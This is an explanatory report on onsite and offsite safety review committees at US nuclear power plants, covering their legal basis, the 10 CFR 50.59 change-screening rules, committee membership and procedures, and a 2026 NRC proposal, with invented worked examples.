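# Safety Review Committees at US Nuclear Power Plants, and What They Offer for Reviewing AI Deployment Decisions

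## What the two committees are and why plants have them

A safety review committee at a US nuclear power plant is a standing group that examines decisions, events and trends relevant to reactor safety and advises the executive in charge. Plant operators have traditionally kept two such committees, which can usually recommend actions but not order them. The onsite committee is made up of the plant's managers and specialists and advises the plant manager. The offsite board works above plant level and advises senior executives. It includes people who do not run the plant, often some from outside the company.

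The two-committee arrangement took shape in an industry standard that engineers began drafting in 1969. For decades, plants' operating licences typically included rules for it.

### The operator, the regulator and the two rulebooks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States, inspects the plants and enforces the licence terms. The NRC's *Ninth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2022) places primary responsibility for a plant's safety on the company that holds the licence, known as the licensee. NRC inspectors sample the work and do not approve every procedure and repair, so the licensee has to do most of the checking itself.

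The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which prepared part of that 2022 report, is the US nuclear industry's own body for evaluating plants. It is not a government agency and cannot grant or withdraw a licence.

A licensee's line management is the chain of managers directly responsible for running the plant and producing power. In Constellation Energy Nuclear Group's *Corporate Statement of Quality Assurance Policy* and the program description that follows it, this chain runs from the plant general manager to a site vice president, then through corporate executives to the chief nuclear officer and the chief executive. Under company policy, these managers are expected to keep the plants highly available and reliable while protecting the public and the workforce. The basic reason for having someone else review their decisions is that they are responsible for both output and safety.

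Line management also runs the corrective action program, the plant's system for recording problems, finding their causes and tracking repairs. The committees get much of their information from this program. A problem that nobody records, or that a manager closes too early, may never reach a reviewer in a recognisable form.

Two documents set most of the rules for the committees, and the difference between them matters a good deal later on.

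Technical specifications are operating limits and rules attached to the licence. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications for Westinghouse Pressurized Water Reactors* (1981) has six parts: definitions, safety limits, limiting conditions for operation, surveillance requirements, design features and administrative controls. Most of it concerns equipment. For example, if a reading from a battery cell drifts outside its normal limit but stays within a wider allowable value, the plant may keep operating for up to seven days. The part on administrative controls covers organisation and paperwork, and traditionally contained the rules for review committees. A licensee needs NRC approval of a licence amendment to change any line of its technical specifications.

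The quality assurance program is the licensee's description, accepted by the NRC, of how it controls and checks safety-related work. Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the federal regulations on reactor licensing, requires every licensee to have one. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group applies its program to design, purchasing, maintenance, testing, training and refuelling, among other work. Under 10 CFR 50.54(a), a licensee needs prior NRC approval to change the program only if the change is a reduction in commitment, meaning that it weakens what the program promises.

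### One review close to the work and one at a distance

The onsite committee's main job is to review proposals before the plant manager decides on them. An engineer or a department proposes a new procedure, a test, a modification to safety equipment or a change to the licence, and the committee recommends approval or disapproval. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group has its committee advise the plant general manager "on all matters related to nuclear safety". The onsite committee also investigates violations of the technical specifications and reviews the events that the plant must report to the NRC.

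The offsite board reviews less often and more broadly. Constellation wants its board to see that periodic reviews and audits come from qualified people "free from the pressures of plant operations", and the board advises the chief nuclear officer, several levels above the plant manager. The company gives four purposes for independent review:

- to verify that the plant follows its program, procedures and licence;
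- to review significant proposed changes, tests and procedures;
- to verify that staff promptly investigate and correct events reportable to the NRC;
- to detect trends "that may not be apparent to a day-to-day observer".

The last purpose is the best reason to have reviewers from outside the plant. People who see a plant every day can get used to a slow decline, and a visitor who comes twice a year has a better chance of noticing it. But the visitor also knows less about the plant and depends on what its staff choose to show.

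Constellation's onsite committee sends the chairperson of the offsite board the minutes of every meeting and its reports on violations of the technical specifications. The chairperson can also ask the committee for a special investigation. The offsite board therefore has information for judging both the onsite committee and the plant.

"Independent" has a narrow meaning in these documents. Constellation defines an independent review as one by people without direct responsibility for the work under review. The reviewers may work for the same company. Appendix B similarly requires design checks to be done by people other than the original designers, "but who may be from the same organization". The rules did not generally require reviewers to be independent of the company.

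NRC staff treated the two reviews as separate functions when they assessed an applicant's arrangements. The NRC's *Operational Review* (1981), a chapter of the manual staff used to assess licence applications, calls the first "plant staff review", which should involve people from several disciplines. The second is "independent review", which should be done by an organisation separate from the one that operates the plant. The chapter also describes an independent safety engineering group (ISEG), a full-time team of at least five engineers who work at the site but report to an official off-site. The NRC required an ISEG at some plants after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in addition to the two committees.

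### The names in use

Companies use different names for these committees. The onsite committee is most often called the plant operations review committee, or PORC. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group uses both that name and "Plant Operating Review Committee" in the same document. One station's technical specifications, attached to a copy of the NRC's *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (1978), use "Station Nuclear Safety and Operating Committee".

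The offsite board is commonly called the nuclear safety review board (NSRB), company nuclear review board or offsite review committee. NRC guidance often uses the generic phrase "independent review body". A reader can usually identify a body with an unfamiliar title by whom it advises. The onsite committee advises the plant manager, and the offsite board advises the chief nuclear officer or another senior executive. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which appears in many of the same papers, is a separate body that advises the NRC itself.

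### How the design became standard

The two-level design comes from ANSI N18.7, an industry standard also numbered ANS-3.2. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, wrote it under the procedures of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). According to the foreword of a later edition, *Managerial, Administrative, and Quality Assurance Controls for the Operational Phase* (2012), work began in 1969, before formal quality assurance requirements for operating plants existed. Technical specifications already contained many of the controls later classed as quality assurance. The drafting group, drawn mostly from power reactor operation, set out to define those controls in one place.

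The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, endorsed the draft standard in *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (1972), known as Safety Guide 33. The guide is dated 3 November 1972, one day after the draft. The draft defined an "abnormal occurrence" so that plants would know which events they had to send to independent reviewers, who would then report to management and recommend ways to prevent a repeat.

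Safety Guide 33 also endorsed a separate quality assurance standard, N45.2, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, and users found the two standards confusing to use together. The American Nuclear Society's committee therefore revised its 1972 edition into a single standard for operating plants, N18.7-1976. The NRC renamed its guide Regulatory Guide 1.33 and adopted the new edition in the first revision. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* dates that revision to February 1977 and the second to February 1978.

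In the 1978 revision, the NRC staff approved the standard and also strengthened its provisions on review. In N18.7, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a guideline, and provisions on onsite review used "should". The staff judged those guidelines important enough to treat as requirements, except for one about screening subjects of potential concern. A company that promised to follow the guide was therefore promising more onsite review than the standard alone required. N18.7 also called for the independent review body to examine changes to the technical specifications before the plant put them into effect. The guide recommends that the body examine them earlier, before the company sends them to the NRC.

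The society published new editions of that text in 1982, 1988, 1994 and 2006, but the NRC endorsed none of them. In 2013 the NRC endorsed the 2012 edition in *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)*, the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.33. Existing licensees could still stay with the 1978 guide as long as their licensing basis, the body of rules and commitments on which their licence rests, did not change. By then plants' practices had already diverged. According to the American Nuclear Society, many had used the NRC's change processes to get approval for their own alternatives.

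### What binds a plant and what does not

No NRC regulation requires a power plant to have a PORC or a nuclear safety review board. The requirement is in other documents, and its legal force depends on which one.

| Document | What it contains on review | Force on the licensee | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC regulations | Appendix B: a quality assurance program, with checks by people who did not do the work. 10 CFR 50.36: technical specifications, including administrative controls | Binding | The NRC, by rulemaking |
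| A plant's technical specifications | Traditionally, the committees themselves and their duties | Binding as part of the licence | The licensee, but only with an NRC-approved amendment |
| A plant's quality assurance program | The licensee's promises about review and audit, often including both committees | Binding once the NRC has accepted it | The licensee alone, unless the change is a reduction in commitment |
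| Regulatory Guide 1.33 and the staff's review manual | Methods that the NRC staff will accept | None until a licensee commits to them | The NRC staff |
| ANSI N18.7 | The review functions in detail | None until a licensee commits to it | The American Nuclear Society's standards committee |

The lower rows become binding on a plant through the licensee's commitment. The standard is voluntary, and the NRC's guides let applicants propose another method. But the NRC staff interprets an applicant's unqualified statement that it conforms to the 1978 guide as an agreement to comply with the "requirements" of N18.7 as the guide modifies them. Under the 2013 guide, NRC staff may not tell a licensee that departing from the guide is a violation unless the guide is part of the plant's licensing basis.

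In practice, applicants had good reason to commit to N18.7. Under 10 CFR 50.40(b), the NRC must find a company technically qualified before granting it a licence, and the NRC staff tested that partly by comparing the company's review arrangements with the standard. An applicant could offer an alternative, but copying the standard was easier than persuading the staff that the alternative was good enough.

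Technical specifications set firmer requirements for the committees. A regulation, 10 CFR 50.36(c)(5), determines what their administrative controls section must cover, including review and audit. The regulation leaves the details open, and the NRC supplied them through templates. Its review plan for technical specifications, NRC (1981), lists four, one for each reactor vendor: Babcock and Wilcox, Combustion Engineering, General Electric and Westinghouse. An applicant marked up the template for its type of reactor, filled in the blanks and settled any differences with NRC staff. Unlike the template, the finished version was legally binding, because the NRC issued it as Appendix A of the operating licence.

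For example, the specifications of the station with the Station Nuclear Safety and Operating Committee require that committee to review and approve the plant's operating and radiation control procedures, and changes to them, before they are used. The committee may review and approve certain temporary changes afterwards, within 14 days. A manager who skipped the committee would violate the plant's licence as well as a company rule.

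Two plants can therefore have nearly identical committees on very different legal footings. The difference widened after the NRC's *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance* (1995) described how licensees could move review and audit rules from the technical specifications to the quality assurance program. The rules for a particular plant and year are in the licence and the quality assurance program then in force.

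## Which decisions must be reviewed

The two committees review proposals before the plant acts on them and events after they happen. The NRC's *Operational Review* (1981), the manual chapter on review arrangements, focuses mainly on how a licensee handles "proposed changes, tests, and experiments" and how it reviews unplanned events.

A reactor trip or a broken operating limit is hard to overlook, but it is harder to pick out which proposed changes need review. A plant makes far more small changes than a committee of senior managers could read, so engineers do much of the sorting first, under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59. What the committee sees depends on how well they apply that rule.

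### What goes to each body

The appendix on review in Constellation Energy Nuclear Group's quality assurance program gives the onsite committee an itemised list of duties and the offsite board more general ones.

| Matter | Goes to | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures and programs that the technical specifications require, and changes to them | Onsite committee | Reviews those that need a regulatory evaluation under the 50.59 screening program |
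| Other procedures and programs affecting nuclear safety | Onsite committee | Reviews those that the plant general manager selects |
| Tests and experiments that affect nuclear safety | Onsite committee | Reviews all proposals |
| Modifications to systems or equipment that affect nuclear safety | Onsite committee | Reviews all proposals |
| Changes to the licence or technical specifications | Onsite committee | Reviews all proposals before the company sends them to the NRC |
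| Reductions in commitment in the quality assurance program | Onsite committee | Reviews the proposed change |
| Violations of the technical specifications | Both | The committee investigates, and the board's chairperson receives its report |
| Events reportable to the NRC | Both | The committee reviews every event, and the board's review of events covers investigation results and recommendations |
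| Hazards and trends in operation | Both | The committee looks for potential hazards, and the board should check that the organisation responds to adverse trends |
| Results of audits and assessments | Offsite board | Should monitor them for items that could affect safety |
| The quality assurance program as a whole | Offsite board | Reviews its status and adequacy at each site at least every two years |

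The trigger for review differs from row to row. Every licence change goes to the onsite committee automatically. A modification goes only if someone decides that it affects nuclear safety. A procedure change goes only if the screening result requires it or the plant general manager wants the committee's view.

The onsite committee must also reach its own conclusion on whether a proposed procedure, test, modification or licence change needs a licence amendment, and it records that conclusion in writing or in its minutes.

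Constellation's board mostly reviews events, trends and audits, and learns about many proposals from the onsite committee's minutes. Boards traditionally had to review more. Under the NRC's older template technical specifications, the board read the safety evaluations for changes, tests and experiments that the plant had completed under 50.59, to verify that they hadn't needed NRC approval. It also reviewed changes that did need approval, proposed licence amendments, violations and reportable events.

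Two more items on that older list covered significant abnormalities in equipment performance and any recognised sign of an unanticipated deficiency in design or operation. Neither depends on a legal threshold, which is useful because equipment can behave oddly for months without violating a technical specification or meeting the criteria for a report to the NRC. Constellation's list does not include unexplained abnormalities. The nearest item is the onsite committee's duty to review operations for potential hazards, which leaves the committee to decide where to look.

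"Reportable event", by contrast, has a legal definition. Under 10 CFR 50.73, a licensee must send the NRC a written report on, among other things, a shutdown required by the technical specifications, serious degradation of a main safety barrier, or a condition that could have prevented a safety system from working. A separate NRC proposal from September 2026 would update the requirements for reporting non-emergency events, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

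### How 10 CFR 50.59 sorts plant changes

The Atomic Energy Act requires a licensee to seek a licence amendment for significant changes to its plant or procedures. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule issued in July 2026, the agency has substantial discretion to define "significant". The NRC sets the threshold in 10 CFR 50.59.

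Under 50.59, engineers compare a proposed change with the plant as described in its updated final safety analysis report. In this report, the licensee describes the plant, states what its safety equipment must do, and analyses how the plant would behave in a range of accidents. The licensee must keep the report up to date.

Plant staff first check which rules apply. Some subjects have their own change rule, such as 10 CFR 50.54(a) for the quality assurance program. A proposal that changes the technical specifications goes straight to a licence amendment.

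The engineer then screens the proposal by deciding whether it would affect a design function described in the safety analysis report, the way operators perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. Under the industry's guidance, only adverse effects require a full evaluation. Replacing a pump with an equivalent one would normally not require one, but replacing it with a pump that delivers less water would. A test requires a full evaluation if it would use equipment outside its design limits or in a way inconsistent with the safety analysis report.

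The full evaluation is a written answer to eight questions. The company needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report already evaluates;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction, already evaluated, of equipment important to safety;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident already evaluated;
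4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any already evaluated;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any already evaluated;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding or the containment building;
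8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses to establish the design or analyse its safety.

If every answer is no, the licensee can go ahead without asking the NRC. It must keep the written evaluation and send the NRC a brief summary at least every 24 months. If any answer is yes, the licensee can apply for a license amendment, redesign the change or drop it.

The last criterion prevents a licensee from changing its calculation method to avoid an unfavorable result. A licensee may alter an element of its existing method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. It may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved that method for the specific application. In 1997, NRC staff advised the Commission that comparing results from two different methods was not a valid basis for a decision under 50.59. The engineer had to analyze the plant before and after the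 change with the same valid method.

### What "more than minimal" means

The rule does not define a minimal increase. Engineers use NEI 96-07, guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation. The NRC endorsed it in Regulatory Guide 1.187. The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* dates the original version of that guide to November 2000.

Most judgements about frequency and likelihood are qualitative. Under NEI 96-07, an increase is minimal if it is so small or uncertain that an engineer could not reasonably conclude that the frequency has gone up. If the engineer calculates a figure, an increase of up to 10 percent in the frequency of an accident is acceptable. The company needs NRC approval if the likelihood of a component malfunctioning more than doubles.

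The test for consequences is more exact. It uses the calculated radiation dose to people after an accident:

largest minimal increase = 10% × (regulatory limit − current calculated dose)

The new dose must also stay within the value that NRC staff normally accept for that accident. If the limit is 25 rem and the current calculated dose is 5 rem, the remaining margin is 20 rem, so an increase of up to 2 rem is minimal.

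The allowance shrinks as the dose approaches the limit, but a series of changes can still use up much of the margin. Ten changes that each took the full 10 percent would use up about 65 percent of the original margin, and each would have passed. The formula doesn't require an engineer evaluating the tenth change to add up the other nine, but a committee that has reviewed all ten is more likely to notice the total.

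### The older "unreviewed safety question" test

Before the 1999 revision, a licensee needed NRC approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". The term still turns up in older technical specifications and committee charters. A change involved such a question in any of these circumstances:

- the probability or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction already evaluated "may be increased";
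- the change might create the possibility of an accident or malfunction of a different type;
- the change reduced the margin of safety "as defined in the basis for any technical specification".

Read literally, the test did not allow even trivial increases. If a new relay might fail very slightly more often than the old one, the company needed an amendment. Engineers who thought this absurd could interpret the rule as allowing some increase, but it did not specify how much. The term "margin of safety" also caused problems, because the basis sections of technical specifications often did not define a margin clearly.

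The NRC says it revised the rule because licensees had applied the old criteria inconsistently. The new rule, published on 4 October 1999, explicitly permitted minimal increases and replaced the margin-of-safety test with the criteria on barrier limits and methods of evaluation. The NRC wanted to keep control over the safety margins and conservative assumptions on which it had based the licence. The Commission said licensees would have "only a small degree of flexibility in methods" where results were becoming less conservative.

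The 1999 rule also changed the committees' job. A reviewer could object to any increase under the old test, but disputes are now more often about how large the increase is, and the reviewer has to be able to follow the calculation.

### An illustrative plant change

The following example is illustrative, with an invented plant and invented numbers.

A plant has two containment spray valves, which open after a large pipe break. The sprays cool the containment building and wash radioactive iodine out of its air. The valve motors are wearing out, and their manufacturer no longer makes them. An engineer proposes replacements that take 35 seconds to open a valve instead of 20. The safety analysis report gives the 20-second figure, but the technical specifications do not.

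| Stage | Document | Onsite committee | Offsite board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Design change package | Not involved | Not involved |
| Applicability check | Form recording which change rules apply | Not involved | Not involved |
| Screening | Screening form with reasons | Not involved | Not involved |
| Full evaluation | Written answers to the eight criteria | Not involved | Not involved |
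| Committee review | Minutes, with a recommendation and a conclusion on whether the plant needs an amendment | Reviews the package and the evaluation | Chairperson receives the minutes |
| Approval and installation | Plant manager's approval, work orders and test results | Has given its advice | Not involved |
| Follow-up | Updated safety analysis report and summary for the NRC | May review later problems | Reads the evaluation, if the plant keeps the older list of duties |

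No other change rule applies and the technical specifications don't need to change, so the engineer moves on to screening. Slower valves delay the sprays, which adversely affects a design function described in the safety analysis report, so the change needs a full evaluation.

Several of the eight questions are easy to answer. The valve motors cannot make a pipe break more likely, and opening the valves more slowly does not create a new type of accident. The calculated containment pressure peaks before the sprays start in either case, so the change does not affect the barrier limit.

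The new motors are slightly less reliable. The engineer estimates that the chance of a valve failing to open rises from 1.0 to 1.2 in a thousand, well short of doubling. The accident analysis already assumes that one spray valve fails, so the dose calculation also covers the consequences of that malfunction.

Delaying the sprays leaves more iodine in the air for a short time, which raises the calculated dose at the site boundary from 5.0 to 5.3 rem. The limit there is 25 rem, so an increase of up to 2.0 rem would still count as minimal. The engineer repeats the calculation for operators in the control room, where the limit is 5 rem. Their dose rises from 3.0 to 3.1 rem, within the allowable increase of 0.2 rem. Both calculations use the method already in the safety analysis report, so the change does not depart from an approved method.

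The remaining question is whether a motor failure could have a new result. These motors use the same simple relays as before. If each motor instead had a digital controller running identical software, one software fault could disable both valves at once. The plant would then need a licence amendment, unless the safety analysis report had already evaluated that outcome.

If all eight answers are no, the package goes to the onsite committee. A member from operations might ask whether the emergency procedures depend on spray starting within a certain time. A member from maintenance might ask how the plant will test the new opening time. If the committee is satisfied, it recommends approval to the plant manager and records that no amendment is needed.

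Suppose instead that the control room dose had risen by 0.3 rem. The company would have to apply for a license amendment or find faster motors. Before the company sent the application to the NRC, the onsite committee would review it, and so would the offsite board if the plant had committed to the NRC's 1978 guide.

### Where the sorting fails

The screening form is the most vulnerable document in the example, because if the engineer had written on it that a 15-second delay had no adverse effect, there would have been no full evaluation. Constellation's list sends every modification that affects nuclear safety to the onsite committee, but people who have just concluded that a change has no adverse effect on a safety function are unlikely to think it qualifies. Committee review of procedure changes explicitly depends on the screening result, except for changes the plant general manager selects.

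A wrong "no" at screening also means that no evaluation is written, so the offsite board has nothing to review and the change does not appear in the summary that goes to the NRC. An auditor or NRC inspector may still review the screening form as part of a sample, but perhaps long after the plant has made the change.

An engineer can follow the screening procedure faithfully and still reach the wrong answer if the safety analysis report omits a function or describes it wrongly.

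For changes that do reach a committee, the sponsor writes the review package. The sponsor chooses which accidents to consider, which data to use and how to describe the uncertainty, and usually wants the work to go ahead. A committee with members from several disciplines may notice that something is missing, but it mainly checks whether the sponsor's argument is consistent. An offsite board that reads the same evaluation later is more independent of the plant but has no better information.

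A part that corrodes or wears out is not a proposed change, so it does not trigger a review under 50.59. It has to reach the committees through the corrective action program, as a violation, a reportable event or a worrying trend. If plant staff misjudge the deterioration, they may not classify it as any of these.

The best protection is to let reviewers choose some of their own subjects. At Constellation, they can do this through hazard reviews and special investigations. The company also audits all safety-related functions within each two-year period. Auditors check whether past repairs worked and watch maintenance and modification work directly, and the board can add topics. None of this requires a sponsor to submit a proposal, though somebody has to know where to look.

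### The 2026 proposal to use risk calculations

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would let licensees answer some of the eight questions using results from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how equipment and people could fail and how often those failures would lead to an accident. The NRC did not allow this when it wrote the 1999 rule, though it recognised that it might one day develop the means to do so.

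The most important measures are core damage frequency, which is the estimated number of accidents per year that would damage the reactor core, and large early release frequency, which is the same estimate for accidents that would release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to take protective action.

Under a new paragraph, 50.59(e), a licensee could use small changes in these frequencies to show that any increase in the frequency of accidents or equipment malfunctions is no more than minimal. The model would have to fully cover the proposed change, and the NRC would have to have accepted the model in an earlier application. The plant would also have to keep its safety margins and its defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). The route would be optional, and the other six criteria would still apply.

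The NRC's text limits the new route to the criteria on accident frequency and equipment malfunction. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the route as covering both the likelihood and the consequences of accidents.

If the new motors on the spray valves tripled the chance of failure, from 1 to 3 in a thousand, that would be more than a minimal increase under the present guidance, and the plant would need an amendment. Under the proposal, the licensee could instead enter the higher failure rate in its risk model. If core damage and large releases became only very slightly more frequent, and the plant met the other conditions, it could install the motors without asking the NRC. The radiation dose would still have to pass the existing test.

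The NRC argues that a risk model covers the whole plant and can separate important changes from unimportant ones better than a component-by-component test. That is plausible, and the agency already uses such models in other decisions. However, a review committee would have to rely more on a model that few of its members could check themselves. A committee using such a model would need a risk specialist who had not worked on the proposal.

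A second amendment would let a licensee adopt some new methods of evaluation without prior approval if the NRC had approved its program for verifying and validating them and measuring their uncertainty. The agency argues that the present rule discourages licensees from replacing old calculations with more accurate ones. The NRC would review the process for establishing that methods are credible rather than the individual method, although it would still have to approve the program for each method.

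Digital controls remain a difficulty. The NRC notes that a shared software failure could cause a malfunction with a different result than any previously evaluated. The proposal keeps the criterion that would require a license amendment in that case. The NRC asked the public whether the revisions deal adequately with plants that have moved to digital systems.

The NRC issued the proposal on 1 July 2026. It appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July, with comments due by 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance asked for another 30 days because of the proposal's length (*NIA Public Comments*, 2026). NRC Chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the Commission aimed to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

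The proposal was not yet final in late October, when the NRC completed a separate rule on using data from government reactor demonstrations. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the separate rule was the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the executive order that led to both. Until the NRC adopts a final version of the proposal, licensees and their committees must keep using the 1999 criteria.

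## The onsite committee: members, meetings and decisions

After engineers have screened and evaluated a proposal under 10 CFR 50.59, the onsite committee discusses it and advises the plant manager. Technical specifications used to specify the committee's rules in detail, including the members' job titles, as in Niagara Mohawk's *Administrative Controls* (1995), filed for Unit 2 of its Nine Mile Point station in New York. Later rules are longer and leave more to the company. A full set appears in the committee procedure attached to AmerGen's *Oyster Creek Technical Specification Change Request No. 336* (2007). AmerGen, part of the Exelon group, ran Oyster Creek and Three Mile Island Unit 1 and used the group's standard procedures.

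### Who sits on it

The committee at Nine Mile Point Unit 2 had seven members and advised the plant manager, who was also its chairman. The managers of operations and technical support were vice-chairmen, and the other members were the managers of quality assurance, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection.

AmerGen's procedure provides for a chair and eight other members. Six represent operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and work management, which plans and schedules jobs at the plant. The other two come from regulatory assurance, which handles licensing, and nuclear oversight, the company's internal auditors. The chair is normally one of six senior managers, including the directors of operations, maintenance, engineering and work management. If the plant manager chairs the committee, the site vice president has to approve its recommendations in the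 plant manager's place.

The South Texas plant's *Administrative Controls* (1992) let the plant manager choose the chairman from six members but excluded the quality assurance representative from that role. The document gives no reason, but presumably an auditor who chaired the committee would find it harder to criticise its decisions later.

None of these lists reserves a seat for instrumentation or reactor engineering, although the decision on many proposals depends on one or the other. Those specialists must hold the engineering seat or attend as guests. AmerGen makes the chair responsible for ensuring that the right expertise is present. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group lists twelve fields that its reviewers must cover between them, including nuclear engineering, metallurgy, and instrumentation and control. One person may cover several fields, and the company can use consultants to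 fill gaps.

The chapter on operational review in the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1981) takes its minimum qualifications for members from ANSI N18.1, an industry standard on choosing and training plant staff. AmerGen's candidates sign a form stating which management positions their education and experience would qualify them to hold under that standard or its successor. They must also have read the committee's procedure and be qualified in 50.59 reviews. The plant manager approves the form, and can admit someone without the 50.59 qualification if that person stays out of any review involving a 50.59 screening or evaluation. For Three Mile Island, AmerGen described the minimum qualifications as roughly equivalent to nine years' experience, or a bachelor's degree and five years' experience.

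Because the technical specifications included job titles, a company reorganisation could require a licence amendment. In 1988 Niagara Mohawk created a new executive post and had to request an amendment, partly because the specifications named the executive who received the committee's reports. The proposed pages are in Niagara Mohawk's *Proposed Changes to Technical Specifications* (1988). The company made a similar request after another reorganisation in 1995. The operator of the Summer plant in South Carolina asked to remove the titles of the chairman and members, according to the catalogue entry for its request, the NRC's *Application for amend to License NPF-12*.

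### Quorums, alternates and meeting frequency

| | Nine Mile Point Unit 2 | South Texas | AmerGen | Constellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular members | 7 | 6 | Chair and 8 others | At least 5 |
| Quorum | Chairman or a vice-chairman, plus 4 | Chairman or alternate, plus 3 | Chair or alternate, plus 4 | Chair or a vice-chair, plus 2 |
| Limit on alternates | 2 voting at a time | 2 voting at a time | At least 2 of the 4 besides the chair must be regular members | One third of the voting members |
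| Minimum frequency | Monthly | Monthly | None, meets as needed | Monthly |

The biggest difference is the quorum. Constellation can hold a valid meeting with three people, too few to represent operations, maintenance, engineering and radiation protection. The company partly makes up for this by requiring alternates to have the same expertise as the members they replace. For decisions that affect the whole site, the chair must also ensure appropriate representation.

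AmerGen requires five people for a quorum. Its procedure says that regularly sending alternates when the regular members are available defeats the purpose of the committee. It says the same of counting both a regular member and an alternate from the same department toward the quorum, unless the regular member is chairing the meeting. For a technically complex item, the chair must decide whether the minimum quorum is enough and record the reasons in the minutes.

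Limits on alternates matter because a deputy may know the subject as well as the regular member but find it harder to oppose another department's director. Companies have had reasons to want looser rules. In November 1992 Niagara Mohawk applied to change the membership, alternates and quorum of its committees at both Nine Mile Point units. The NRC's catalogue entry for one of the letters, *Forwards application for amend to License NPF-69*, lists the expected benefit as "more efficient utilization of manpower".

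### One item, from package to decision

The following proposal is invented, but the steps come from AmerGen's procedures.

An operations engineer rewrites a test procedure so that one valve in a safety system stays shut during the test. The valve would normally open automatically in an accident, but under the new procedure an operator would have to walk to it and open it by hand. Replacing an automatic action with a manual one adversely affects a design function, so the change needs a full 50.59 evaluation, and AmerGen's committee reviews every change that has one.

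A qualified reviewer, who cannot be the author, first checks that the procedure is technically accurate and will work in practice. This reviewer also decides whether specialists from other departments should read it. The head of the department responsible for the procedure then confirms that the package is complete, including the 50.59 paperwork and a separate analysis of the effect on nuclear safety. The analysis is useful because a change can pass the 50.59 test and still be a bad idea.

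The committee's coordinator puts the item on an agenda and sends the package to the members. They should read it and settle what they can with the sponsor before the meeting. Under AmerGen's procedure, members should have enough time for a proper review, but there is no set number of days for ordinary meetings. The chair can remove an item that arrives late or let the committee consider one that was not on the agenda.

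At the meeting, the presenter explains the proposed change, its effect on nuclear safety and the conclusion of the 50.59 evaluation. The author and the qualified reviewer do not count towards the quorum, but the head of the sponsoring department can, unless that person was also the qualified reviewer. A member who played a leading part in developing the proposal should withdraw from the decision.

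The member from operations might ask whether the night shift could spare someone to open the valve during an accident. The member from maintenance might know that the handwheel is stiff. The member from radiation protection might ask whether radiation levels after a pipe break would allow anyone to enter that room safely. The engineer who wrote the procedure may have thought of all this, but each member has a professional reason to think of a different part of it.

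The committee then has four options:

- **Approve.** The proposal is acceptable as it stands.
- **Approve with conditions.** The minutes state the conditions and which members must check that the sponsor has met them.
- **Disapprove.** The proposal is unacceptable on nuclear safety grounds, and the sponsor must bring it back to a full meeting before it can go ahead.
- **Remand.** The committee needs more time or more analysis, and has not decided either way.

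Approving a proposal requires a majority of the members present. If there is no majority, the minutes record a disapproval. The minutes also record dissenting opinions, and the plant manager must hear about them before approving the proposal.

In the valve example, the committee might send the procedure back until radiation protection has estimated the dose to the operator. If the estimate is acceptable and the committee recommends approval, the plant manager must still approve the procedure. Under AmerGen's rules, the manager may depart from a recommendation only by choosing a more conservative course.

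The minutes must be clear enough that someone who has not seen the package can understand what the committee reviewed. They must include the important safety questions, the answers, and the basis for the recommendation. If the only entry were "approved", the offsite board could not tell whether anyone had asked about radiation in the valve room.

### Two ways to avoid a full meeting

AmerGen's committee can delegate the first look at an item to a subcommittee, which may consist of one person. The subcommittee answers eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the change would affect the plant's response to an accident, make a reactor trip more likely or reduce the operators' ability to assess the plant's condition. If every answer is no, the full committee does not review the item but hears about it at its next meeting. The valve procedure could not skip full review because one of the questions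 is whether the change has a written 50.59 evaluation, and it had one.

The second shortcut is the "walk-around" review. In limited circumstances, the chair can waive the meeting and let the person who prepared the proposal take it to the members one at a time. The chair and at least four members must take part, with no more than two alternates. Members should have the package two days before they vote, unless the chair agrees to an expedited review. They can send the chair their votes by email or voicemail. The chair hears the results and any comments before casting the final vote.

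A walk-around is quick and leaves a written record, but the members do not hear one another's questions. In the valve example, the radiation protection member's doubts would matter most to the operations member, who might already have voted yes. The person collecting the votes also wants the proposal approved. The method suits a simple change that everyone understands, but it is a poor choice for a proposal that affects several departments.

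### Qualified reviewers

Many procedure changes do not need committee review. Under what AmerGen calls station qualified review, a trained individual checks a new or revised procedure, and the head of the relevant department authorises it. A change goes to the committee if it has a written 50.59 evaluation or belongs to a category that requires committee review. The regulatory assurance manager decides which station procedures are in those categories, with the plant manager's agreement.

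The idea was in use well before Exelon adopted it across its plants. The 1988 specifications for Nine Mile Point Unit 1 assigned procedure reviews to supervisors designated by the station head. The NRC accepted the Exelon version for Oyster Creek and Three Mile Island in December 2002.

AmerGen's reviewers must meet the industry standard on staff qualifications, and they can approve only documents within their own field. The licensing manager certifies the reviewers and the plant manager appoints them. A reviewer who moves to another department has to qualify again. AmerGen's 2007 application ended an option in the two plants' technical specifications that had let reviewers qualify with seven years' experience instead of meeting the standard.

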